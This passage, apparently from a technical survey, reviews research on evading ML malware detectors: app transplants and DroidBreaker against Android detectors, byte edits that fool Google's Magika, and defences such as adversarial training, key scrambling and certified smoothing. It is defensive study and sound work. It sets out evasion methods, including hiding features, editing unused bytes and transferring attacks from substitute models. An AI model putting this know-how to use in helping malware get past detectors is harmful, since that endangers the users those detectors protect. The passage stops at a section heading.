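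The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before the attack, DREBIN detected 5,330 of them and Sec-SVM only 4,108 (69%). The attack on each detector used only apps that detector had caught. The attacker stopped as soon as the score crossed the threshold in the low-confidence setting, but continued until the app scored well within the range of benign apps in the high-confidence setting.

| Detector and setting | Apps altered without a tool error | Share of those that evaded detection |
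|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, low confidence | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, low confidence | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

The errors came from FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool that handled the transplants. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded them as bugs in a research prototype, but an attacker with the same tool would have failed on the affected apps. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds for most apps and less than 2,000 for all of them. A 2024 extended version of the study also tests adversarial training.

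### Why the feature count was misleading

The designers of Sec-SVM had measured its robustness by the number of features an attacker must change. By that measure it was a clear improvement, and the new attack did have to add more features to evade it. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that the measure overestimated its robustness, because adding the extra features took the attacker little effort when one transplant could bring many. The altered apps also had similar overall statistics regardless of which detector they were built to evade, and most stayed within the normal range for benign apps.

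The extra features probably made the tool fail more often, because larger transplants gave it more chances to go wrong. In the low-confidence setting, it failed on 10.5% of the apps aimed at DREBIN and 19.6% of those aimed at Sec-SVM, though the comparison is rough because the two groups contained different apps. A defence that depends on bugs in the attacker's tool is still unlikely to last.

### Whether the altered apps still worked

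Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their edits preserve an app's behaviour because the added code never runs. They also ran what they called a smoke test, checking that the altered apps installed and started on a simulated phone. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on 100 malicious apps and tested the altered versions more strictly.

They installed each original app and its altered version on a real phone, operated both in the same systematic way for four minutes, and recorded calls to security-relevant Android functions. An altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, did not run the injected code, and still called the monitored functions that the original had called.

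| Attack | Passed the smoke test | No fatal errors when run | Same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Same, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Same, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE (2020) | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero (2023) | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

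The original code produced only four altered apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM. The first repair changed the always-false condition, which the transplant tool had not detected as a place to insert code. The apps then installed but crashed at startup, because FlowDroid had added malformed copies of standard Android classes. After those were removed, every app ran, but many no longer made all the original calls. Scano and colleagues attribute the missing calls to the inserted conditions, which can affect how the app runs even though the code they guard does not. (The paper's text gives 38 successes at this stage, but its table gives 32.)

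Scano and colleagues could not get ADE to produce altered apps, so the results for it come from apps that its developers had released. ADE makes small changes to an app, but it sometimes put a web address in a memory slot that cannot hold text. AdvDroidZero, another transplant attack, evaded DREBIN with 84% of the apps in one dataset. Scano and colleagues estimate its success rate at 48% after adjusting for apps that no longer worked.

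These tests are good evidence that successful installation is a poor guide to whether an app works. They are weaker evidence about the apps that Pierazzi and colleagues made in 2020, since the tool's behaviour depends heavily on the versions of the Android software around it. Scano and colleagues were also promoting a rival attack, and four of them had helped to design Sec-SVM. Their test can also fail a working app. Of DroidBreaker's four failures, two involved apps that broke even when unpacked and rebuilt without changes, and the other two were caused by the monitoring tool. Some failures of the older attacks may have similar causes.

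DroidBreaker uses much smaller edits. For example, it adds a web address in a new method of its own, without the network code in the earlier example. It can also hide existing features by renaming classes, encrypting web addresses and calling functions indirectly. Hiding features could therefore work even against a detector in which added features can only raise the malware score, a defence that Pierazzi and colleagues considered promising.

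The attack evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM on all 100 apps, changing an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. An attack that edited the feature vector directly, without having to produce an app, needed just as many changes. For these detectors, having to build a real app barely limited a careful attacker, because many of the features are names and strings that the attacker can add or hide almost one at a time.

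The repaired transplant attack planned to change an average of 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but it actually changed 20.7 and 26.6. Side effects therefore made up about three quarters of the changes against DREBIN and half of those against Sec-SVM. Replacing DREBIN with the hardened Sec-SVM raised the number of changed features about sixfold for DroidBreaker but by less than a third for the transplants, so the apparent benefit of Sec-SVM depends on how the attacker edits the app.

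DroidBreaker also had some effect on commercial products. Across about 70 scanners on VirusTotal, the average share that detected an app fell from 27% to 13%. Re-signing the original apps with a new certificate reduced it to 22%, so about a third of the drop required no change to the code.

### Which constraints an attacker must meet

Scano and colleagues accept that an altered app must build and keep its behaviour, but not that every attack must meet the constraints on plausibility and preprocessing. An app that gets past an automatic detector may never reach a human analyst. They also point out that nobody had tested whether the transplanted apps looked genuine to analysts. Pierazzi and colleagues had inferred plausibility from the code's origin in real apps, although the conditions around that code were artificial.

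This objection is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' rules, under which a malware author needs only a working payload. A plausibility test belongs in the threat model only if someone will look at the result, and then it needs human judges. An earlier attack on software that identifies a program's author, for example, included a survey of developers.

The case against the preprocessing constraint is weaker. Scano and colleagues say that no machine learning malware detector has yet used a preprocessing step and that finding unreachable code reliably is difficult. But in the example they print, the condition that keeps an injected call from running tests a constant set a few lines earlier, and ordinary compiler optimisation could detect this. They say they could harden their edits with techniques from earlier work. The reported evasion rates may not hold if a defender adds a preprocessing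 step before they do so.

### Learning against an arbitrary set of changes

The theory of robust learning does not need a distance either. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, let U(x) be any non-empty set of inputs that the attacker can substitute for x. The robust risk of a predictor h is the probability that at least one of them causes an error:

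R(h) = P( h(z′) ≠ y for some z′ in U(x) ).

A norm ball is one choice of U, the set of inputs an attacker may substitute for the original. For a program z, U(z) could be the set of all transformed programs T(z) that satisfy the constraints Γ. The correct label y must be the same for every program in the set, so the definition of U must require that T preserve the program's semantics.

Montasser and colleagues asked when a learner can find a robust predictor from a finite number of examples. Their answer uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of predictors is by the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning with two labels, a finite VC dimension is enough for the learner to succeed by choosing the predictor in the class with the fewest training errors.

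Robust learning can fail with that method even when the VC dimension is 1. Suppose two inputs both have the correct label +1, and each has a separate ball around it. Four predictors label both inputs correctly. One makes no errors anywhere, one errs at a single point in the first ball, one errs at a single point in the second ball, and one errs at a single point in each. No two predictors err at the same point, so no pair of inputs receives all four combinations of labels, and the VC dimension is 1. But the predictors' robust errors on the two balls take all four combinations. With more balls, the gap between ordinary and robust complexity can grow without limit.

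Montasser and colleagues extended this construction to a class for which no proper learning rule is guaranteed to find a robust predictor, however many examples it sees. A proper rule must return a member of the class, and the class does contain a perfectly robust predictor for each data distribution in the proof. The proof uses ordinary balls as attack sets, so the difficulty does not come from an unusual choice of attack set.

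They also proved that, for every U, an improper rule, which may return a predictor outside the class, can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension. The number of examples it needs is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives an extra condition on the class and the attack set under which proper learning also works, and suggests that most natural cases satisfy it.

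When the attacker has at most k options for each input, the number of examples needed grows roughly with log k. This slow growth is encouraging for software, where a few thousand optional edits give an enormous number of combinations. In one test, DroidBreaker kept an average of 3,080 candidate edits per app. If every subset were allowed, k would be 2^3080, but log₂ k would be 3,080.

These results concern the number of training examples, and they take U as given. They do not provide a practical way to find the worst program in U(z) or to decide whether a program belongs to that set.

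### Putting a price on edits

Γ separates valid edits from invalid ones but doesn't assign them penalties. In early work on spam, Dalvi and colleagues gave each alteration a penalty and looked for the set of edits that would get a message past the filter with the lowest total penalty. The two approaches can be combined by restricting the attacker to valid edits and also limiting the total penalty.

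Scano and colleagues include a simple budget of this kind. They list k possible edits and let tᵢ = 1 if the attacker applies edit i and 0 otherwise. If h(z, t) is the resulting app and f its malware score, the attack is

minimise f(φ(h(z, t))), subject to ‖t‖₀ ≤ λ.

An l_0 count again limits the attacker, but it counts edits instead of changed features. In the black-box tests, λ was 300 and the attacker could make at most 40 queries.

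To search efficiently, DroidBreaker uses a matrix E that records which features each edit adds or removes. In the earlier example, the column for the copied function is (0, 1, 1, 1), and multiplying it by the weights gives a change in score of −0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.4. The attacker can therefore compare edits by their total effect on the score, including side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to calculate these side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues could do it for DREBIN by matching strings, though they allow for cases where the matrix is only approximate.

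Counting every edit equally is still crude, because adding a permission takes one line while hiding a function call takes a new class. Giving edit i a weight cᵢ would change the limit to Σᵢ cᵢtᵢ ≤ B, where B is the largest total allowed, but the weights are hard to choose. DroidBreaker's white-box attack increased file size by 0.17% and changed 8.6 components on average, compared with 23.87% and 913.5 for the repaired transplant attack. An attacker may not care about either difference if both apps evade detection and work. Human labour may matter more, and neither study quantified it. Running the transplant attack took seconds or minutes per app, but before it produced working apps, Scano and colleagues had to contact its authors, try several combinations of software versions and repair the code twice.

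## Adversarial training carried over to malware detectors

Adversarial training needs a new attack on each training example every time the model sees it. For images, PGD generates these attacks quickly, and every result is still an image. For malware, the attacks must be either working programs generated at the same rate or feature vectors that may not correspond to any program. Findings differ on how well training on such vectors protects against working malware.

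### Adding features in place of moving pixels

Many detectors represent a program as a list x of zeros and ones, in which each entry records whether a feature, such as a permission, is present. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues adapted adversarial training to such lists in 2017, for Android apps. Their attacker can add features but not remove them, since removing one might break the app, and can add at most 20. The allowed set is

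S(x) = { x′ : every x′ᵢ is 0 or 1, x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ k },

with k = 20. The training problem then has the same min-max form as for images, with S(x) in place of the norm ball.

In 2018, Abdullah Al-Dujaili and colleagues posed a min-max problem of this kind for Windows programs, also over binary features. The attacker normally alters only malicious programs, so S(x) contains only x when the program is benign.

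PGD's small steps don't suit binary features, because an app either has a permission or doesn't. The defender can instead use the gradient to rank the features the app lacks, and set the most promising one to 1. This changes the gradient, so the defender recomputes it and repeats the process until the detector errs or the search has added k features. Never removing a feature and stopping at k replace PGD's projection step. Another approach allows fractional values during the search, then rounds them to 0 or 1 and restores any feature the original program had.

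A linear detector's slopes never change, so the worst attack is to add the k missing features that count most strongly as benign. A neural network's slopes can change as features are added, so ranking the features by slope gives only a guess at the worst attack. Checking every combination is impractical, because if a detector uses 10,000 features and an app has 50 of them, there are more than 10^61 ways to add 20 more.

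The limit of 20 is not based on any constraint that attackers face. Pierazzi and colleagues consider constraints on the app itself a more realistic threat model, and they report that evading Sec-SVM takes changes to more than 50 features on average.

### What a working example costs

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured how long attacks took in three domains: text classification, the detection of botnet traffic (messages between computers that criminals control remotely), and Windows malware.

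| Domain | Attack | Realistic | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug, a cheap attack specific to text | No | 0.15 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 |
| Text | TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms | Yes | 0.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD on the features | No | 0.12 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE, which keeps the features consistent | Yes | 0.95 |
| Malware | PGD on the features | No | 0.002 |
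| Malware | MoEvA2, which obeys constraints written as formulas | No | 36 |
| Malware | AIMED, which edits the program file | Yes | 45.3 |

At these speeds, PGD would take 20 seconds to produce 10,000 malware examples, and AIMED would take more than five days. Full adversarial training would need another 10,000 on every pass through the data. The realistic attacks also take more human work, because someone has to design edits that keep a program working and run the edited programs in an isolated machine.

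Many malware studies use adversarial retraining, a simpler form of adversarial training. The defender creates adversarial versions of the training files, adds them to the training data and trains the model again. This works for any kind of classifier, including decision trees, but if the defender does it only once, the adversarial examples are not updated as the model changes.

### PDF detectors and the features an attacker must keep

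In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong, Li and colleagues tested whether easily computed adversarial examples are good enough for training four detectors of malicious PDFs. Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which paths through a document's object structure are present, out of 6,087 and 961 possible paths respectively. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. One version keeps the numbers, and the other records only whether each is zero.

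Tong and colleagues hardened each detector by repeated retraining:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Attack every malicious file in the training data and collect the resulting feature vectors.
3. Add the new vectors to the training data and train again.
4. Repeat until the attack finds nothing new or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

In one version, the attack in the second step changed the feature vector directly, with a penalty for larger changes. The other version used EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a real PDF. EvadeML produces many variants, runs them in a sandbox to check that they are still malicious, and breeds new variants from those that score best against the detector. Tong and colleagues then attacked all the hardened detectors with EvadeML. The detectors trained on EvadeML served as a baseline, because a poor result for the feature-vector training,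 which takes less computation, could otherwise have meant that EvadeML was impossible to resist.

Retraining on EvadeML was effective for all four detectors. Retraining on altered feature vectors was effective for the two content-based detectors but inadequate for the two structure-based ones. Binary features alone can't explain the difference, since one of the content-based detectors used them too.

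The fix that Tong and colleagues found suggests a reason. A malicious PDF may depend on JavaScript, and deleting the JavaScript tag makes the file harmless even though the change is tiny under any l_p norm. If the training attack can switch that feature off, the detector trains on many vectors labelled malicious that lack it, and learns to give less weight to good evidence. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it alone without losing the malicious behaviour. Standard statistical methods failed to identify such features, so they wrote an algorithm to find them and prevented the training attack from changing them. With this restriction, training on feature vectors became effective for the structure-based detectors as well. The defender needed a partial description of valid edits, which takes far less work than producing a valid PDF for every example.

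Detectors hardened on real PDFs generated by EvadeML were fragile when Tong and colleagues attacked them with other methods that produce working files. Detectors hardened on feature vectors, with the conserved features fixed, were robust to all of those methods, including attacks that changed the supposedly conserved features. A real attack tool makes only certain kinds of edit, so a detector can learn to recognise just those edits. A search over feature vectors covers more variations, including many that no real PDF could have, and this may have protected the detectors against tools that the defender had not tried.

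Retraining on feature vectors worked less well for Android. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that detectors retrained this way were either less effective or completely ineffective against attacks on real apps. Retraining on one attack that edited real apps sometimes protected against others, unlike in the PDF experiments. The two studies used different detectors and attacks, so neither result is a general rule about how robustness carries over between realistic attacks.

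### Why the answer changes with the domain

Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same experimental design in each domain. They hardened one version of each model with unrealistic examples and another with the same number of realistic ones, then tested both against a realistic attack. The unrealistic examples were effective for botnet traffic, helped only to a limited extent for text, and did not protect the malware model. Generating more unrealistic examples did not make them as effective as realistic ones.

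To find out why, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the attacks moved each example. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose an attack that takes little compute adds only feature A to a program, while an edit that keeps the program working can add only feature B. The changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. Training on the first change makes the detector rely less on A but doesn't change how it treats B. If the working edit adds both features, the similarity is about 0.71, and the training should help in part.

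They also measured how far each attack goes, which they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = D(x, x̂) / D(x, xⁿⁿ),

where x̂ is the altered example, D is Euclidean distance, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. Dividing by that distance makes the figure comparable between domains. In the text and botnet cases, the unrealistic attacks followed similar directions to the realistic ones and were about as aggressive. The unrealistic attacks on malware went in different directions and made much smaller changes than AIMED.

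This explanation fits the results, but it came after them and rests on only three cases. The botnet test was also the easiest for the attack that takes less compute, because FENCE keeps traffic features consistent with one another but still edits features, so both attacks changed the same list of numbers. An attacker who changes the traffic itself might change those numbers differently.

For Android, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) added adversarial training to the study of the transplant attack. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) systematically varied the data, the features, the type of classifier, the size of the allowed change, the share of attacked apps in the training data, and whether those apps could exist.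 It still used an l_p limit in training, but tested the hardened detectors with realistic attacks.

They found that realistic examples help preserve accuracy on unaltered apps but improve robustness only under some conditions. Adversarial training worked better when the detector used few features, most of them in regular use, provided the model and the training attack suited each other. This agrees with the PDF results, where the content-based detectors had 135 features and the structure-based ones up to 6,087. The share of attacked apps in the training data controlled the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

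The type of classifier mattered too. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a linear detector has too little capacity to retain what it learns. When training adjusts its weights to stop a new attack, it may undo an adjustment that stopped an earlier one. A more flexible model can change its decision boundary to stop both attacks.

They also warn against reporting only the final robustness of a hardened model. If an ordinary detector catches 60% of the altered apps and the hardened one catches 70%, adversarial training has added ten percentage points. Reporting only the second figure makes the training look much more effective than it was. For malware detectors, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model is not always the worst case, although researchers usually assume so for images.

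*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) hardens detectors with reinforcement learning on real objects rather than applying the image method directly, because of the gap between features and real files.

### Training on raw bytes

An attacker facing a detector that reads raw bytes does not have to turn features back into a file, because the new bytes are already the file. The attacker must still change only bytes that the program does not need. Keane Lucas and colleagues applied PGD to this problem in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023). They used existing methods of editing program files, and trained detectors on low-effort versions of the attacks, with few steps, so that the detectors would withstand high-effort versions.

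In *RoMA*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to increase robustness while using less computation. Their model assigns malware to one of 18 hacking groups rather than deciding whether a file is malicious, and the attacker wants it to name the wrong group. They collected 6,360 files and used a fifth of them for testing.

RoMA first runs every training file through a common packing tool. The attack may then change most of the old DOS header, a gap of one kilobyte before the first section, unused space between sections, and up to 100 kilobytes at the end. Like the earlier attacks on MalConv, it works on the vectors that represent bytes inside the network. It applies one of 50 stored perturbation patterns to each file, then takes one FGSM step. After each change, it picks the byte whose vector is nearest to the result. It keeps improving the stored patterns during training. The loss also penalises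 the model when clean and attacked files from the same group produce different internal signals.

| Training | Unaltered files | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 70 steps | Carlini-Wagner | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 24.1% | not given |
| FGSM | 87.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 84.7% | 2,707 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 88.7% | 31.9% | 25.6% | 86.7% | 3,519 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 89.6% | 36.9% | 31.6% | 88.7% | 4,965 |
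| RoMA | 91.0% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 88.0% | 2,379 |

The PGD rows use the method of Lucas and colleagues, adapted to this task. They show that adding a few steps in training improves robustness against attacks with many more steps, but makes training considerably slower. RoMA more than doubles the robust accuracy in half the time. Its 0.9-point lead on unaltered files is less impressive, since it amounts to about 12 files in this test set.

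The large gain needs stronger tests. Without the stored patterns, robust accuracy falls from 80.1% to 14.2%, so most of the robustness depends on one component. Sun and colleagues tested only PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, neither of which was designed to target that component. The FGSM-trained model kept 84.7% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 10.3% under PGD, so the Carlini-Wagner attack was too weak here to confirm the gain. A query-based attack would help rule out gradient masking.

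The budget is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues constrain the attack with the usual ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and set ε to 0.6 in the tests, but δ is a change to the byte vectors, which each model learns for itself. If training pushes the vectors apart, the same ε allows fewer changes, and the model looks more robust even though an attacker could still write any byte into the unused space. A count of changed bytes would have made the models easier to compare.

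Sun and colleagues rely on the file format to keep the altered programs working and do not report running them. Their results are evidence that RoMA resists two gradient attacks on bytes that a program doesn't use. The results do not cover an attacker who rewrites instructions, as Lucas and colleagues did to evade byte-based detectors in their earlier study. They also do not measure whether malware gets past a detector.

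### Magika and the cost of a larger budget

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* studies Magika, a publicly released Google neural network that identifies the types of billions of files. Magika is one of the tools Gmail uses to decide how to scan attachments, since it can't run its most advanced scanners on all of them. Gmail first checks an attachment for known signatures, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file: the first 512, 512 from the middle and the last 512. If an attacker makes it mistake a PDF for another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

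At the time, the public Magika model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so anyone could compute its gradients. The researchers, most of them at Google, used a search that estimates from the gradient which bytes matter most, tries new values for them and keeps the best. When they ignored whether files still worked, changing five bytes misled Magika about 90% of the time on a test set of 1,130 files covering 113 types. They then tried seven common formats, changing only bytes that the format lets anyone change, such as those in comments. Reaching the same success rate took 13 bytes, less than 1% of what Magika reads. With no limit on the number of bytes, the attack always succeeded.

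The researchers measured the size of an attack by the number of bytes it changed, so that they could compare defences and show how few changes were needed to fool the model. They conceded that malware writers have no reason to keep that number small.

To test the whole system, the team, with Google's permission, sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. They had picked a file that popular antivirus products missed, and had to get it past other file-type checks in ways that could make it harder for a victim to open. The test shows that fooling the router can defeat the system, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. Neither do the success rates above, which count misidentified files.

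If Google kept a separate model private, attackers could still develop attacks on substitute models and use them against the private one. With one substitute that differed from the target only in its random starting point and data order, attacks that changed 10 bytes fooled the target 35% of the time. Training more substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them brought the rate close to that of a direct attack. Giving the private model a different architecture, or having it read slightly different parts of the file, made the attack take more work but did not stop a well-resourced attacker.

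The team then tried adversarial training on a private model, with budgets of 5, 10 and 15 changed bytes. A larger budget made the model more robust, but attacks that exceeded the training budget succeeded almost every time. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% without adversarial training to 97% at 10 bytes and below 90% at 15. Even the drop to 97% triples the number of errors, an increase the researchers considered too large at Gmail's scale.

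An attacker loses almost nothing by exceeding such a budget. For most common binary formats, the team could make room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes among the first 2,048 without damaging the file. An attacker who far exceeds the budget on an image eventually changes what the picture shows, whereas a PDF remains the same document whether 15 or 16 bytes in a comment are altered.

The team computed the training attacks on the fixed public model, whereas Mądry and colleagues, working with images, attacked the current version of the network throughout training. Training the private model against its own worst cases might have given better results, but the researchers did not pursue this, partly because an attacker could train substitutes in the same way.

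Google deployed a defence based on a secret key instead. Before the network reads a file, one round of the AES cipher scrambles each 16-byte block, and the network learns to classify the scrambled data. More rounds hide the key's effect better but destroy patterns the network needs, so accuracy drops sharply. One round adds less than a microsecond per file. An attacker who trained 512 substitute networks with other keys succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes.

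This defence makes the public model much less useful to an attacker without making the private one robust in the usual sense. An attacker who obtained the key and parameters, or who ran a large enough search by querying the deployed system directly, could still fool the private model. Changing many bytes at random also sometimes worked.

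## Guarantees for pixels and guarantees for byte sequences

After adversarial training, a stronger attack might still succeed where earlier ones failed, for malware detectors as well as image classifiers. A certificate rules this out for a stated set of inputs by proving that no input in the set changes the prediction. For images, the set is usually an l_2 ball. For programs, researchers have tried several kinds of sets, including all files within a given edit distance.

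### What a proof adds to a test

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which the proof covers the whole set. An attack overestimates robust accuracy and a proof underestimates it:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a proof covers 45% of the test images and the best known attack fails on 60%, the classifier is robust on somewhere between 45% and 60% of them. A better attack or a tighter proof would narrow that range.

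Exact verification is infeasible for large networks, so most methods are conservative and may fail to certify an input even when no adversarial example exists.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f, the base classifier, into a new classifier g that decides by vote. To label a picture x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f for a label, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same label to every x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

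R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. With two labels, the proof looks for the worst possible f, the one that gives the winning label to 90% of the copies around x and to as few as possible around x + δ. This f turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Its share of winning votes around x + δ is

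Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

For a perturbation of length 0.5, the share is Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.61, so the label still has a majority. At a length of 0.64, the share falls to one half. No other f gives a lower share, so the proof does not depend on the network's internals.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee without knowing more about f. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares at x makes g change its label at x + δ. The guaranteed set is therefore exactly an l_2 ball. The Gaussian noise determines this shape, regardless of what changes an attacker can actually make.

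The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical l_2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64. An ordinary network classifies such noisy pictures poorly, so the defender trains the base classifier on them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods that use other noise distributions and certify l_1 balls. On CIFAR-10, at an l_1 radius of 0.5, three of these methods reached a certified accuracy of 56% to 70% with noisy training pictures and only 10% to 13% without them, hardly better than guessing among ten classes.

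Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They guessed the winning label from 100 noisy copies of the image, then used another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit for p_A. They took p_B to be at most 1 minus that limit. The resulting radius had at most a 0.1% chance of being too large. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because a finite sample cannot rule out rare errors.

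Predicting a label without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by looking for a perturbation just inside the certified radius that splits the vote almost evenly. The classifier may then abstain, even though the certificate still holds.

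For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius:

| l_2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by its full range, 255/255, or 1,000 values by 8/255 each. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

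### Other proofs for images and newer scores

Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the possible range of every signal in the network. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The proof is complete if the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other label. The ranges tend to become too wide because the method ignores how signals depend on one another. For a − a, it would give −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero.

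Another method limits how fast the scores can change. If a network has a Lipschitz constant of L, moving the input by a distance d moves its list of scores by at most L × d. For l_2 distances, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified radius as

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

With L = 1 and scores of 3.2 for "stop" and 2.3 for "yield", the radius is 0.9/1.41 ≈ 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example. This proof requires only one run of the network and no sampling. Finding a small L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 give L = 1,024, which would shrink the radius to 0.0006. Designers therefore build networks from layers with a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect signals without stretching them.

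Most earlier Lipschitz networks had no more than 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with one to two billion and report certified accuracies on ImageNet up to 8 points higher at a radius of 1. For smoothing, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 has risen from the 49% reached by Cohen and colleagues to 71%, a figure cited in *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023). The 2026 paper on Laplace-bridged smoothing claims to make certification nearly ten times faster.

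These radii are small compared with the perturbations attackers use in tests. RobustBench lets an ImageNet attacker change every value by 4/255. For a photograph of the usual size, that is an l_2 perturbation of about 6.1, twelve times the radius of 0.5.

### Deleting bytes in place of adding noise

Gaussian noise makes no sense on bytes. Adding 0.7 to opcode 116 (jump if equal) gives 116.7, which is not a byte, and rounding it to 117 (jump if not equal) reverses the condition. Even if the noise worked, the certificate would cover the wrong files, because an l_p ball contains only files of the same length, and inserting a single byte shifts everything after it. Adding the noise to MalConv's embedding vectors would avoid the rounding, but the certificate would still cover only files of the same length.

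Huang and colleagues smooth a detector by deleting bytes at random. Their method, RS-Del, works as follows:

1. Delete each byte of the file independently with probability p, and close the gaps.
2. Let a detector that has trained on such fragments label what is left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take a vote.

The fragments would crash if anyone ran them, but a static detector doesn't run anything.

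Let μ be the probability that a fragment of a malicious file gets the label "malicious", and suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. Now delete the same positions from the original and the altered file. With probability p^r, all the altered positions disappear, the two fragments are identical and the detector must give them the same label. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, which have a total probability of 1 − p^r. The share of "malicious" votes for the altered file is therefore at least

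μ − (1 − p^r).

The file keeps its label as long as this is at least one half, which means p^r ≥ 1.5 − μ. With p = 0.97 and μ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.51. Since 0.97²² ≈ 0.512 and 0.97²³ ≈ 0.496, the certificate covers up to 22 replaced bytes.

Insertions work similarly. If the deletion removes all r inserted bytes, what remains is an ordinary fragment of the original, so the share is at least p^r μ, and the limit is again 22. Against a weaker attacker who can only delete bytes, the share is at least 1 − (1 − μ)/p^r, which stays above one half for up to 128 deletions.

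For mixtures of the three edits, Huang and colleagues align the two files along their longest common subsequence, the longest list of bytes that appears in both in the same order. They prove that replacements are the worst case. The bound μ − 1 + p^r therefore holds for every file within edit distance r, although the smoothing only deletes bytes.

At a radius of 128 there are more than 10^308 of those files, too many to check one by one. RS-Del instead needs 1,000 votes for the prediction and another 4,000 to calculate a lower bound for μ.

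### What RS-Del certifies

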